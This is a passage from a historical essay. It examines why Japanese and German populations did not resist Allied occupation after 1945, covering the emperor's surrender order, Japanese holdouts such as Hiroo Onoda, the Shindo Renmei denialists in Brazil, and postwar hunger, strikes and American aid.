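Anami and other senior generals agreed to obey, but some of their subordinates did not. On the night of 14–15 August, a group of officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka killed the commander of the Imperial Guards division, which protected the palace. They issued false orders in his name, occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording the emperor had made for broadcast the next day, but failed to find it. General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in the Tokyo region, refused to join them and persuaded the troops to withdraw by morning. Hatanaka shot himself, and Anami had killed himself a few hours earlier.

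The plotters accepted the emperor's authority but believed that his advisers had misled him and that a last stand would protect the throne. They had to forge orders because the soldiers would not have followed a major against their own commander. The emperor's order did not stop some men from disobeying in his name, but the coup failed because the generals above them would not disobey.

At noon on 15 August, Japanese radio broadcast the emperor's recorded speech. He had never spoken to the whole nation before. He did not use the word "surrender", but said that Japan had accepted the Allies' joint declaration and that fighting on would destroy the Japanese people. He asked his subjects to make peace by "enduring the unendurable and bearing the unbearable". He also warned them against "any outburst of emotion which may engender needless complications", and said that it had been possible to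 preserve the structure of the imperial state. Anyone who wanted to keep fighting for the emperor now had his word that the throne had survived and that fighting would harm it.

At four o'clock the next afternoon the emperor ordered all his armed forces to stop fighting. The government warned MacArthur that the order might take up to twelve days to reach every theatre, and could not say when the front-line troops would receive it. It flew members of the imperial family to the overseas commands as the emperor's personal representatives, because commanders might take a written order or radio message for an Allied trick but could hardly dismiss a relative of the emperor.

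On 17 August the emperor issued a second rescript, or imperial proclamation, to soldiers and sailors. His explanation for the surrender varied with the audience. He had spoken to his commanders about unfinished defences, and in the broadcast he mentioned the enemy's new and cruel bomb. To the armed forces he cited the Soviet entry into the war and left out the bomb. Because his explanations differed, any one of them is weak evidence of why he decided to surrender. The differences also suggest that he and his advisers did not expect an order alone to be enough, and looked for reasons that each audience could accept without shame. Army officers, for example, could blame the Soviet attack without admitting that the Americans had beaten them.

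### Two weeks without an occupier

On 17 August Prince Higashikuni, a member of the imperial family and an army general, replaced Suzuki as prime minister. The most serious defiance after the coup came at Atsugi, a naval airfield south-west of Tokyo where MacArthur's advance party was due to land. Captain Yasuna Kozono, who commanded the fighter group there, refused to accept the surrender, and his pilots dropped leaflets urging people to fight on. Within about a week the navy had removed him and regained control of the base.

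Meanwhile sixteen Japanese envoys flew to Manila, led by Lieutenant General Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff. Kawabe told the Americans that Japan would carry out their demands, but he asked for more time because he could not predict how soldiers and civilians would react. MacArthur's chief of staff gave him three extra days, and a typhoon added two more.

The first Americans, about 150 communications specialists and engineers, landed at Atsugi on 28 August, and 4,200 airborne troops followed two days later. *Japan's Surrender* calls the landing "a great, though calculated, military gamble", because a small force was entering a country where huge numbers of soldiers still had access to weapons. The plan depended on the emperor's ability to control his people. About 1,000 armed aircraft were available in case the Japanese resisted the marines' landing at the Yokosuka naval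 base on 30 August.

According to the Marine Corps history, the Japanese had disabled the coastal guns before the landing, hung white flags on the gun positions and stationed a man with keys and an inventory at each warehouse. They had sent away anyone they considered "hot-headed" and brought in police from Tokyo to keep the population apart from the landing force. The garrison at Yokosuka had fallen from about 50,000 men to less than a tenth of that.

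No Allied troops were in Japan to enforce the surrender when Japanese soldiers began to disarm, so the presence of occupiers cannot explain why they did. Japanese commanders knew, however, that the Allies could still resume bombing and invade. The government used the two weeks before the occupation began to find the men most likely to attack the Americans and move them out of the way, which foreign troops could not have done themselves.

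### An army that disbanded itself

The Allies also used the Emperor's authority to disarm Japan's forces through their own commanders. The *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* gave MacArthur the text of General Order No. 1, in which Imperial General Headquarters, "by direction of the Emperor", ordered its commanders to cease hostilities and surrender. The Supreme Commander's *SCAPIN-1* (1945), which carried the same order, required those commanders to disarm their men completely and hand over the weapons intact. The police in the main islands kept their arms and stayed at their posts.

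In a further directive, *SCAPIN 2*, MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, told Imperial General Headquarters to carry out the demobilization. When the headquarters closed in September, the army and navy ministries took over the work. On 2 October the Japanese government submitted a plan for finishing it. MacArthur approved the plan on 14 October in *SCAPIN-137* (1945), on condition that the government treat the plan's dates as "absolute maxima" and finish earlier where it could. In December the ministries became demobilization ministries, whose only purpose was to bring the forces home and disband them.

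Japanese soldiers in the home islands handed their rifles to their own officers and went home on the orders of their own command, without becoming prisoners. They had been trained to see surrender as a disgrace, so this removed one of their strongest reasons to refuse to lay down their arms. In Germany, by contrast, the Americans captured soldiers in the field, broke up their units, separated them from their officers and had to guard and feed them.

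Self-demobilization was also risky because, until the last men left, Japan had a functioning chain of command that officers could have used to hide weapons or prepare an underground. The British had accepted a similar risk in northern Germany when they kept German commanders in place. In both countries the officers used their authority to get men home.

The process took longer overseas. According to *Occupation of Japan*, an undated account on the US Army's website, all Japanese forces had gone home except for several hundred thousand men in areas under Soviet control. Men in Soviet captivity could not join an underground in Japan, but they were a small part of the total, and men in any other camp could not join one either.

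### Did the emperor's order end the resistance?

The emperor's order best explains when and how completely the armed forces stopped fighting. Japanese cities had been burning since March, and the blockade had been cutting off food and fuel for longer, yet units kept fighting until the middle of August. Then nearly all of them stopped within weeks, including undefeated armies in China and South-East Asia that had no military reason to lay down their weapons at that moment. Buckley concludes that imperial commands ended the fighting and that the vast majority of the forces obeyed. A small number of soldiers, mostly in isolated places overseas, never accepted the order.

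Kyushu is a further test, because Ketsu-Go would have put millions of enrolled civilians there in the path of the invasion. American marines landed at Sasebo on 22 September and at Nagasaki the next day, and met no resistance. Their corps reported that Japanese compliance was "as nearly correct as could be humanly expected". By then, though, Tokyo had been quiet under occupation for three weeks, so people in Kyushu already knew that the Americans were not exterminating anyone.

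The emperor did not achieve this alone. MacArthur later called him a "complete Charlie McCarthy", a famous ventriloquist's dummy, and claimed that he had acted automatically on advice throughout the war. Buckley leaves open whether the emperor took the initiative in August or others pushed him. Either way, the order worked because the generals passed it on and suppressed the men who defied it. Shoji argues that the emperor's open distrust affected the army's general staff more than the military situation did. Kawabe wrote in his diary at the time that "His Majesty has no trust in the military", which is better evidence than the politicians' later memoirs. The entry shows that the emperor could break the leadership's will to fight when defeat had not.

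The generals' obedience also depended on the terms of surrender. Buckley describes wartime studies by the War Ministry, which concluded that the emperor could not keep his position once foreign troops occupied the country, and this implied that the army would prefer to fight on. Shuster and Shimodaira (2020), in *Conditional Surrender*, argue that the Allies in effect compromised on unconditional surrender by allowing the emperor a role, and that this influenced Japan's decision. If the Allies had announced that they would depose him, he might never have given the order to surrender, or more officers might have followed Hatanaka, though nobody can know how many. By not doing so, the Allies avoided the most likely cause of a wider mutiny.

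Bombing, blockade and the Soviet attack mattered mainly because they led the emperor to order the surrender. Buckley thinks the Soviet entry may have been decisive, since some Japanese leaders had still hoped that Moscow would mediate. He also cites Leon Sigal's finding that neither the atomic bombs nor the Soviet attack changed anyone's mind in the cabinet or the high command about ending the war. On that account, events gave the emperor an occasion to intervene, and his intervention decided the matter. He would not have given the order without these pressures, so the order and the pressures are not competing explanations for the surrender.

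Civilians also had their own reasons to accept the surrender. Klein writes that malnutrition was widespread in the last two years of the war and that black-market rice sold for about 70 times the legal price after the poor harvest of 1944. Hungry civilians were likely to be relieved that the air raids had stopped, and few had the strength or food to support guerrillas. The Volunteer Fighting Corps relied on the army for its leaders, weapons and plans, and the army was now disbanding itself under the surrender order. A civilian who still wanted to fight would have had to start from nothing, against the emperor's declared wish and watched by an armed Japanese police force.

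## Japanese soldiers who fought or hid for years after the surrender

After August 1945, a small number of Japanese soldiers overseas stayed in hiding, and a few kept fighting. The last two holdouts came out of the jungle in 1974. These soldiers had the same training as the millions who laid down their arms, but they had not received an order to stop that they trusted. Their cases help show how much the order mattered.

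The historian Beatrice Trefalt (2003), in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975*, counts about 65 of these holdouts, whom she calls stragglers. Dash, in *Final straggler*, gives more than 120 for the years from 1947 to 1974. The figures may differ partly because Trefalt's study begins with the men who returned in 1950. Neither figure includes men who died in hiding and were never found.

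Most of the known holdouts were in Guam, the Philippines, Indonesia and New Guinea, where the fighting had broken up Japanese units before the surrender. On Guam the Americans had destroyed the garrison by August 1944, a year before the emperor's broadcast. The survivors no longer belonged to a working chain of command, so the surrender order that stopped whole armies in China could not reach them in the same way. For years nobody looked for them. The Japanese repatriation office generally presumed missing men dead, partly because the army had taught its soldiers to die rather than survive a defeat.

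### Hiroo Onoda on Lubang

Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda had trained in guerrilla warfare at a branch of the Nakano School, the army's school for intelligence officers. In December 1944 the army sent him to Lubang, a small Philippine island, to destroy its airstrip and pier and lead guerrilla operations. His orders forbade him to surrender or to kill himself. American troops took the island early in 1945, and Onoda went into the mountains with Private Yuichi Akatsu, Corporal Shoichi Shimada and Private Kinshichi Kozuka.

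About forty other Japanese soldiers on Lubang surrendered in March 1946. Onoda later wrote that they surrendered out of hunger, but the men themselves remembered realizing that the war was over. His own group explained away every message that reached it.

| Date | Message | How Onoda's group explained it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | A note from islanders that the war had ended on 15 August | Nobody would still be shooting at them if that were true |
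| Late 1945 | Leaflets with a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines | An American forgery |
| February 1952 | Letters and photographs from their families, dropped by air | A trick |
| 1959 | Search parties with loudspeakers; Onoda's brother was among the searchers | A fake American rescue operation |
| Various years | Newspapers and magazines left by searchers | American intelligence material, or signs of new alliances in a continuing war |

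Hiroo Onoda and his companions had a sensible reason to think the war was continuing, because people were still shooting at them. It was also at least possible that the leaflet was fake. According to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*, he thought it contained too many errors to be genuine. Trefalt notes that his theories were often far-fetched but always consistent with the war continuing. A more detailed newspaper will not persuade someone who believes the enemy can forge a whole one.

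Akatsu left the group in September 1949 and gave himself up six months later. The others regarded this as desertion and became more cautious. Philippine soldiers killed Shimada in 1954. In October 1972 police shot Kozuka dead while he and Onoda were burning rice that villagers had harvested. They meant the fires to show Japanese forces that the group was still on duty.

The islanders suffered far more. Trefalt writes that the holdouts had killed more than thirty people on Lubang since 1945 and injured many others. In early 1959 they shot and killed a Filipino labourer, and in his memoirs Onoda describes firing at someone on a ridge while he and Kozuka watched men building a road. Farmers could not work their fields safely. HistoryNet quotes a member of a large family in the town of Looc as saying that a death there "feels like a death in the family". In 1996 the town council asked Onoda to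 compensate the families of seven people.

### The order of 9 March 1974

Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old Japanese traveller, went to look for Onoda after the press covered Kozuka's death. He camped alone on Lubang, and Onoda approached him within days. Suzuki told him the war was over, and the two men talked into the night. Onoda carried a transistor radio and knew that another holdout had been found on Guam two years earlier. He said he would surrender only if his former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, ordered him to in person.

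Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, flew to the island, and on 9 March Onoda stood to attention while Taniguchi gave him his orders. Taniguchi told him that the Fourteenth Area Army had ceased all combat by imperial command and that headquarters had relieved Onoda's unit, the Special Squadron, of its duties. Its men were to stop operations at once and report to the nearest superior officer or, if they could find none, to American or Philippine forces. Onoda gave himself up the next day, and President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned him.

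Taniguchi probably told Onoda nothing he had not already heard. Akatsu had told a committee of the Japanese parliament in 1959 that the others must have understood that the war was over after a search party came in 1954, but that they feared retribution for the people they had killed. He was guessing, since he had left the group years before. The ghostwriter of Onoda's memoirs later said that Onoda had known the truth. But Onoda burned rice to signal to a Japanese army, which would have made no sense if he knew that the army no longer existed. Much of what is known about his reasons, however, comes from Onoda himself, who sold his story to a magazine and had an interest in seeming dutiful rather than afraid.

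Onoda accepted Taniguchi's order whether or not he still believed the war was going on. If he did, Taniguchi convinced him that it had ended. If he did not, the order gave him permission to stop fighting, which even an accurate newspaper could not.

### Guam and Morotai

In January 1972, two local hunters caught Sergeant Shoichi Yokoi on Guam, where he had been hiding since 1944. He soon said he had known since about 1952 that the war was over and that Japan had probably lost. He stayed hidden because he thought that failing to die in battle had made him a deserter, and that the Japanese army would court-martial and perhaps execute him. He was also convinced that the Americans or the islanders would kill him. He had no contact with anyone during his last eight years in hiding, after he found the skeletons of two companions who had apparently died of food poisoning. At a press conference he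 spoke of his shame at returning.

Yokoi was afraid because Japanese soldiers saw a serious difference between surrendering with the whole army on the emperor's order and giving themselves up alone. One Guam veteran said that until the late 1960s the island's veterans' association was split into two hostile groups, men the Americans had captured before the surrender and men who had surrendered on a superior's order. If veterans in peacetime Japan still cared about the difference, it is less surprising that Yokoi did. Learning of the defeat could not help him unless he was also assured that nobody would punish him.

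Sergeant Masashi Ito and Private Bunzo Minagawa hid on Guam until May 1960, when islanders caught Minagawa looking for crabs. According to the first reports, he seemed convinced that the war was still going on, and he protected Ito by insisting that he had met nobody for sixteen years. Once he began to believe that his captors would not kill him, he helped them find Ito. The Americans let both men telephone their families from the hospital on the island, and both men asked obscure questions about the past to check that the voices were genuine. They still feared being killed until they left the American airbase near Tokyo and saw that foreign troops did not occupy the whole country.

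After returning to Japan, Ito said that he hated the military, and he regretted that the country had not put the emperor on trial. His case shows that a soldier could hide for sixteen years without being a fanatic.

Private Teruo Nakamura held out longest, on the Indonesian island of Morotai, until he surrendered to a search patrol in December 1974. He was from Taiwan, which Japan lost when it surrendered, so the army he had served no longer had any claim on him. He held out nine months longer than Onoda but, unlike Onoda, surrendered without a former commander coming to relieve him, so the length of time a man held out is a poor measure of how strictly he followed orders.

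### The emigrants in Brazil who denied the defeat

A much larger group of Japanese civilians in Brazil also rejected the news of the surrender. The country had more than 160,000 Japanese immigrants by the end of the war, according to the BBC's *Japanese Murders in Brazil*. Japanese-language newspapers had stopped publishing in 1941. Many immigrants distrusted the Brazilian press and relied on short-wave broadcasts from Tokyo, which kept implying that Japan was winning. According to Discover Nikkei's *Exodus of Japanese Immigrants in South America*, they could not believe the news of the defeat even when Tokyo Radio broadcast the emperor's announcement.

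*Split and antagonism in the Japanese community (1)*, from Japan's National Diet Library, gives a slightly different sequence, in which the news at first stunned the immigrants and many of them later began to insist that Japan had won and that the reports of defeat were propaganda. Most community leaders accepted the defeat, but most ordinary immigrants, especially in outlying areas, did not. In September a rumour spread that a Japanese warship was bringing a delegation to console them, and people travelled to the port of Santos to meet it. Swindlers sold yen to those who expected to go home to a victorious Japan.

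In October 1945 the Red Cross delivered a copy of the emperor's rescript with a message from the foreign minister. Chibata Miyakoshi, a former diplomat, planned to tour the settlements and explain both documents. People who believed Japan had won called him a traitor, and he sent printed copies instead because he judged the journey too dangerous. His group also asked the American consul for recent Japanese newspapers, which did not arrive until mid-March 1946.

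The best-known of the groups in Brazil that denied Japan's defeat was Shindo Renmei, which Bahiense (2006) translates as the Association of the Path of the Subjects. The New Statesman (2008) describes assassins, mostly poor young immigrants, who worked in groups of five with Japanese flags wrapped around their bodies under their shirts. By the end of 1946 they had killed 23 men and injured 147 people. One of the dead was Jinsaku Wakiyama, a retired Japanese army colonel who had accepted the defeat. Brazilian mobs attacked Japanese immigrants in return, whether or not they belonged to Shindo Renmei.

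A message from the Japanese prime minister did not persuade the believers in victory that Japan had lost, and neither did a meeting that the São Paulo state government held with some 600 of them. Brazil arrested many members of Shindo Renmei. The leaders who accepted the defeat gave the American consulate the names of 52 people, some of them under arrest, with the addresses of their relatives and friends in Japan. Postcards from those relatives and friends reached Brazil in December 1946. The last killing was on 10 January 1947, although the quarrel went on until the mid-1950s. The arrests and the postcards came so close together that it is hard to say how much either contributed to ending the killings.

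Scholars disagree about why the denial of Japan's defeat was so violent. Okamoto (2024) attributes the killings to Brazil's wartime persecution of the Japanese, under a dictator who let the police torture and murder. Bahiense dates Shindo Renmei to 1942 and sees it as an attempt to preserve a Japanese identity in Brazil. If either is right, many immigrants had reasons to want a Japanese victory that proof of the surrender could not remove.

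These emigrants are an important exception to the power of the emperor's words. Soldiers in Japan heard those words from their own officers and could see the burnt cities. The Diet Library notes that some Japanese in Hawaii and Peru, and some prisoners of war overseas, also believed Japan had won, without having seen the destruction at home.

### Making a surrender order believable

Onoda accepted the order to stop fighting when Taniguchi, whom he knew and who had the authority to command him, gave it to him face to face at a meeting Onoda had asked for. Neither familiarity nor authority had been enough on its own. He had rejected his family's letters, hidden from search parties that included his brother, and rejected an order in General Yamashita's name. Taniguchi had also joined the searchers in 1972–73, without success. Suzuki made the meeting possible by coming alone, whereas earlier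 searchers had come with police or soldiers, who might shoot.

Ito and Minagawa trusted their relatives only once they could question them, which is impossible with a leaflet or a loudspeaker. Other holdouts took less persuading. In January 1946, twenty soldiers left a tunnel on Corregidor, at the entrance to Manila Bay, after reading in a newspaper that the war had ended. One of them had found the newspaper while fetching water, so they had less reason to suspect that someone had planted it. On the Pacific island of Peleliu in 1947, a Japanese admiral persuaded Lieutenant Ei Yamaguchi and 33 men, who had been attacking American marines, to surrender.

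In August 1945, the emperor's relatives took his order to surrender to the armies overseas, delivering it to commanders the soldiers already obeyed. Whole units surrendered together, so no soldier had to decide alone whether the news was true or whether giving up was desertion.

### About 65 men out of three and a half million

By Trefalt's count, roughly one in 54,000 servicemen overseas became a long-term holdout. The number who disobeyed was higher. Large numbers of Japanese soldiers fought for Ho Chi Minh in Vietnam, and others joined Indonesia's war of independence. They knew that Japan had surrendered, so Trefalt does not count them. Some had practical reasons for not going home, and none was resisting the occupation of Japan.

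When Yokoi returned, Japanese newspapers blamed his years in hiding on military training and pre-war schooling. Trefalt points out that the whole army had received the same indoctrination, but most soldiers did not hide in the jungle for decades. Some veterans said they had only pretended to believe it. Allied planners who feared a country of fanatics had therefore given too much weight to what soldiers had learned to say about surrender.

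The comparison does not isolate the effect of the order, however. Besides lacking a command they could trust, holdouts were cut off from their comrades and from transport home, and they could not see what had happened to Japan. Islanders who had suffered under Japanese rule also had reason to kill them. The men who obeyed may have done so as much because they were hungry and wanted to go home as because the emperor had told them to.

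Soldiers who never received the order to surrender did not usually wage guerrilla war either. In Burma, sick and starving soldiers who had not heard of the surrender were still trying to retreat. Yokoi hid from the people of Guam rather than attacking them. Onoda's group on Lubang did kill people, but it had no supporters among the islanders and could not replace the men it lost, so by the end only Onoda was left. After his return, an angry Lubang veteran remarked that plenty of other Nakano School graduates had surrendered when they should have.

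## Destruction, hunger and relief in both countries, 1945–1949

The soldiers who obeyed the surrender orders went home to ruined cities and short rations. Hunger may have kept them quiet, as British intelligence officers in Germany believed, or American aid may have won them over. These explanations are in tension, because the first depends on how badly people were living and the second on how much the occupiers helped them.

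### What the war had cost

In *Enduring the Unendurable*, Harding counts two million Japanese soldiers and nearly 700,000 civilians dead. For Germany, the military history blog Globe at War gives about 5.1 million military dead, nearly 1.2 million of whom died in Soviet captivity. Giles (1997) reports in *Stunde Null* that Germany had 170 women for every 100 men in 1945.

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
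| Military dead | About 5.1 million | About 2 million |
| Civilian dead | Hundreds of thousands in air raids alone | Nearly 700,000 |
| Soldiers taken prisoner | 11 million over the whole war | Few before the surrender; several hundred thousand in Soviet hands after it |
| Housing | Large parts of most big cities in ruins | 9 million people homeless |
| People arriving | Millions of refugees and expellees from the lost eastern provinces | 3.5 million soldiers overseas at the surrender, and millions of settlers |

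According to Globe at War, about a third of the German men born between 1915 and 1924 were dead or missing. Men born in those years would have been in their twenties in 1945, the age at which guerrilla groups find most of their recruits. Millions more men were in Allied camps, so Germany was short of young men at first, while Japan had several million soldiers at home when the emperor surrendered. Both countries still had enough men for an insurgency, because a few thousand guerrillas can tie down a much larger army.

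The bombing and the flight from the east did more harm to the networks that guerrillas need. Guerrillas depend on neighbours they can trust to hide them, feed them and keep quiet, but air raids had scattered city families, and refugees were living among strangers. Displaced people can make good recruits because they have little left to lose and a home to win back. But the Germans from the east had lost their homes to Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, and could not have recovered them by fighting American or British soldiers.

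Defeat on this scale also discredited the people who might have led a resistance. Harding writes that the Japanese turned their anger on the militarists who had lied about the need for war and then failed to protect civilians from its consequences. American bombers had flown low over the cities and met little opposition, because Japan had sent its best equipment and men abroad. Stafford notes that most Germans were eager to turn their backs on the Nazis and to forget how fervently many of them had supported the party. *A Separate Peace?* (Barnes, 2020), which compares the occupations of Japan and Iraq, argues that years of war and bombing, followed by a public surrender, made it clear to the Japanese that resistance was futile. On these accounts, people did not resist because they had lost faith in the cause and its leaders, rather than because they were too weak to fight.

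Harding reports that senior Japanese officers, among them Seizo Arisue, stockpiled weapons and hundreds of millions of yen for a guerrilla movement against the incoming Americans, but the plans came to nothing. Meanwhile looters took the stores that the army had set aside for a last battle, drove them away in convoys of trucks and sold them on the black market, where many gangsters made their fortunes. The army's disarmament was therefore less orderly than the Americans' official reports suggest. Because people were hungry, supplies that could have kept guerrillas going for months were worth more as goods to sell.

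### Rations on paper and food received

The authorities in both countries set an official daily ration and often failed to deliver it. In the British zone of Germany, the ration for "normal consumers", whom Germans nicknamed "maximum do-withouters", was 1,550 calories, according to *Waiting for Special Rations* (German History in Documents and Images). The authorities cut it to 1,000 in late February 1946. Jan De Graaf's *Arbeiten ist eine Magenfrage* ("work is a question of the stomach", 2019), a study of coal miners in the Ruhr, gives figures for cities there. Weekly figures for Hamburg come from a minister's answer to the British Parliament, recorded in Hansard as *Food Demonstrations, Hamburg*. Those for Tokyo come from the historian George Solt. The figure for autumn 1945 is the least certain because it comes from *American food policy in occupied Germany*, a volunteer-written page on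 Military Wiki.

| Place | When | Calories a day |
|---|---|---|
| American and British zones | Autumn 1945 | About 1,200 |
| British zone | From late February 1946 | Official ration of 1,000 |
| Tokyo | Six months of 1946 | About 775 received, from a ration of 1,042 |
| Ruhr, some cities | Late January 1947 | 800 to 1,000 |
| Hamburg | Four weeks in April and May 1947 | 1,400, 1,430, 950 and 800 received, from a ration of 1,550 |

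The average American adult ate 3,200 to 3,300 calories a day at the time, according to Military Wiki's *Food in occupied Germany*.

In the bitterly cold winter of 1946–47, ships carrying food were trapped in ice and the railways cut back their services. Families in the Ruhr used up the potatoes they had stored for the winter, and the mining office in Dortmund reported that people spoke of a famine with some justification. The shortage continued after the thaw. *Food Crisis in Ruhr*, a Reuters report from a New Zealand newspaper on Papers Past, describes the Ruhr in early May as entering the third week of its worst and longest food crisis, with rations of about 800 calories. That spring the official ration in the British zone's large cities went back up to 1,550 calories, so the published figure does not reliably show what people ate.

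Food shortages were only part of the cause of hunger in Germany. In Hansard's *Food Situation*, the Foreign Office minister Hector McNeil blamed faults in distribution more than scarcity. He may have wanted to deflect blame, since Germans ran much of the distribution. But De Graaf's miners also asked why bread was easy to find in Dortmund and not in Essen, a short train ride away. Japan had lost rice supplies from its former colonies, Korea and Taiwan, and had poor harvests in 1944 and 1945, just as millions of people were coming home.

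Historians disagree about how many Germans the hunger killed. In October 1945 General Lucius Clay, a senior American commander in Germany, said that many refugees had already died of starvation, exposure and disease. Herbert Hoover, the former American president, reported that starvation had raised deaths among Germans over 70 by 40 per cent in autumn 1946. But Military Wiki cites John Farquharson's evidence that hunger oedema, a swelling caused by starvation, was uncommon in 1946 and 1947. It also cites a report in the British Medical Journal that the death rate in the British zone fell below its 1938 level after June 1946. These accounts could all be true if refugees and the old suffered most while others found extra food.

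Most people found extra food by breaking the law. Millions left Tokyo on overloaded trains to buy food from farmers, some clinging to the roofs. Young women wrapped sacks of rice to look like babies and cooed at them as they passed police officers. The Japanese called this "bamboo-shoot living", because people sold their clothes for food one layer at a time, as a bamboo shoot is peeled. The historian John Dower counts 1.22 million ordinary Japanese arrested for black-market dealing in 1946 and 1.5 million in 1948.

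These figures make it hard to argue that the Japanese kept the peace because they were habitually obedient or afraid of the police, since huge numbers of them broke the law when they had a reason to. But a family could smuggle rice without any organization if it found a farmer willing to sell, and the gangs that ran the larger trade had every reason to avoid trouble with the Americans. The search for food also took up time. Some miners' wives in Essen began queuing for bread at three in the morning, because those who came after five had little chance of getting any.

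### Strikes and hunger marches

Workers in the Ruhr, in the British zone, hardly went on strike in 1945 and 1946. De Graaf attributes this partly to Allied pressure but mainly to a shrinking workforce, which fell from 380,000 miners in late 1944 to barely 100,000 in mid-1945. Foreign forced labourers and prisoners of war, who had made up 42 per cent of the earlier total, had been freed. The remaining miners protested by staying at home. Until January 1947 the average miner worked three shifts a week, because money bought little and he could do more for his family by growing vegetables or trading with farmers.

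This was non-cooperation on a large scale, and it deprived the British of coal they badly needed, but the miners were not trying to drive them out. One works councillor told a meeting in July 1946 that output would rise by itself once a miner saw that his family was no longer hungry.

Open protest began on 13 January 1947, when miners at a pit in Essen held up the morning shift to demand bread. On 3 February miners and workers from Krupp, the steel and engineering firm, marched to the British headquarters in the city. The commandant promised to look into the matter, and over the next few days the Allies delivered 747 tonnes of flour. The stoppages in Essen ended, but others started in nearby towns.

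Women took a leading part. On 18 February hundreds of women blocked the gates of a pit in Herten, and some stayed there through a freezing night. The next day, after the authorities handed out flour, they let the afternoon shift in. At a pit in Gelsenkirchen, women attacked men who wanted to work, and 20 or 30 women surrounded the manager and kept him out. These women directed their violence at other Germans, not at British soldiers.

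A new bread shortage in late March set off a second wave. Papers Past's *German Rations* reports that more than 50,000 people demonstrated across the British zone on 2 April. The miners' union, which had opposed the strikes, called a 24-hour stoppage for the next day. More than 300,000 miners took part, in good order. Willi Agatz, the union's Communist deputy chairman, refused to call it a strike. He wanted a protest heard in Moscow, London, Washington and Paris, and he and his colleagues wanted to regain control of members who had been acting without them. Rations fell further in the following weeks, to their lowest point since the war, but the miners held no more unofficial strikes.

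In Hamburg, about 2,000 shipyard workers staged a sit-down strike on 8 May, and the next day 100,000 people gathered outside the trade union headquarters. McNeil told Parliament that the crowd dispersed quietly after its leaders told people to go back to work. In June more than 30,000 workers stopped work in Cologne, according to a member of Parliament in Hansard (1947). In August 10,000 employees of the engineering firm Siemens demonstrated in Berlin.

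Workers in the Ruhr protested again in January 1948. Plastrik (1948), writing in the American Trotskyist press, reported hundreds of thousands of demonstrators and expected them to be the start of mass action by the region's six million people. Plastrik had a political reason to hope for an uprising, but none followed. TIME's *Anxiety Is Unbecoming* instead describes 50,000 workers who walked out briefly and returned to work without pickets or disorder. One man on his way to a steel mill explained that he was not striking that day because he had gone out the day before.

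Historians disagree about what the miners wanted. The historians Christoph Kleßmann and Peter Friedemann argue that demands for public ownership of the mines were central to the protests of 1947. De Graaf replies that the resolutions passed at the pits were almost entirely about food and hardly mentioned public ownership. He thinks the union leaders added the politics. His evidence is better for what ordinary miners wanted, because he uses the records of their own meetings, but in both accounts the miners were not asking the British to leave. They wanted flour, which only the occupiers could import. A strike or a blockade had a fair chance of getting it, while an attack on British soldiers would have delayed it.

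These protests also suggest that Germans were not too hungry to organize. People living on 1,000 calories a day staged a one-day strike across a whole coalfield within a few days. A guerrilla campaign is more difficult, because it needs people who can hide for months and others who can spare food for them. Hunger did make that harder, but the miners had leaders, meeting places and a willingness to defy orders.

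In Japan the Communist Party blamed the food shortage on American mismanagement and tried to build a political movement around it. The Americans sent grain and troops to contain the protests. In 1946 MacArthur told Eisenhower that he was thinking of diverting 25,000 tons of wheat from Japan's allocation to southern Korea, where he thought the left was exploiting hunger and the danger to American rule was greater. If the Americans sent food where they most feared unrest, a simple comparison of aid and unrest would understate how much the food did to keep order.

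### American aid, in order of date and size

American aid began with food, which the army shipped to prevent disease and unrest. The government paid for it through a fund called Government and Relief in Occupied Areas (GARIOA). The American charity CARE also sent food parcels to Germany from 1946, and a group of charities and churches, the Licensed Agencies for Relief in Asia, distributed food and clothing in Japan. In 1947 the occupation authorities started school lunches in Japan's larger cities. The Marshall Plan began in 1948, although the US Congressional Research Service dates the plan's aid to Germany from 1949. Japan was not part of the plan.

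*U.S. Assistance to Iraq, Post-War Germany, Japan Compared (CRS)* (2006), a Federation of American Scientists summary of Congressional Research Service figures, puts total American aid to Germany up to 1952 at $4.3 billion. The Marshall Plan provided $1.4 billion of this, or about a third, and other programmes provided the rest. Japan received about $2.2 billion over the occupation, almost $1.7 billion of it in grants and the rest in loans.

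Both countries also paid towards their own occupation. In a footnote, Edelstein cites Richard Finn's finding that Japan paid twice as much in occupation costs as it received in American aid, which makes it hard to say that the Americans won Japanese consent with money. The aid could still have made people more willing to accept the occupation. It arrived largely as food that yen could not buy abroad, while Japan paid mostly in yen, for things like buildings and labour. Families in Tokyo also saw the wheat and school lunches but did not see how much their government was spending.

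### Could aid explain the first two years?

The Marshall Plan came too late to explain why no insurgency formed in 1945 and 1946. Government Aid and Relief in Occupied Areas (GARIOA) is a more plausible explanation, but during those years the Allies were also limiting what German and Japanese industry could produce, and the British cut the ration in their zone of Germany by more than a third. If relief had been preventing armed attacks, they should have become more common as food ran short. Instead, the few attacks in Germany were dying out by 1947, while strikes and marches became more common.

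Relief may still have mattered, because without imported grain the winter of 1946–47 might have killed very large numbers of people in the cities, and nobody can say what the survivors would have done. Edelstein calls resources necessary but not sufficient for a successful occupation, and he puts more weight on the population's need for help with rebuilding. That need existed from the first day, so its timing fits the absence of resistance better than the timing of the money does. The weakness of this explanation is that people can badly need help and still hate those who can give it.

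### Power over rations

Another possibility is that the occupiers kept people quiet by controlling their food, however little of it there was. Someone who depends on a ration card has a strong reason not to lose it. De Graaf gives several examples of the British and the mine managers using food in this way:

- Surface workers at one pit who refused to complete ten-hour shifts lost their extra rations for heavy work and their potato deliveries.
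- The British ordered mines to give no canteen meals and no coupons to miners on days when they were absent, even if they were ill.
- From January 1947 miners earned points for regular attendance, which they could exchange for scarce goods such as bacon, schnapps and tobacco.

Miners resented the canteen meals because they could not share them with their families, and absences continued. The points gave the British more leverage. The British treated the protest of 3 April as unexcused absence, so each miner lost a fifth of his monthly points unless he made up the shift. The union told its members to refuse, on principle, to make it up. Some works councils ignored the union, and at one Gelsenkirchen pit the men worked an extra hour a day to keep their points, which caused ill feeling with miners from neighbouring pits.

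The points also set the miners against other workers. Agatz complained that the miners' goods came out of supplies meant for the whole population, and that other unions accused the miners of eating everything. When metalworkers led the strikes of January 1948, most miners did not join. This is good evidence that control over food can divide a workforce and discourage protest. But the British used that control to get coal, and the protest it weakened was a strike movement rather than guerrilla resistance.

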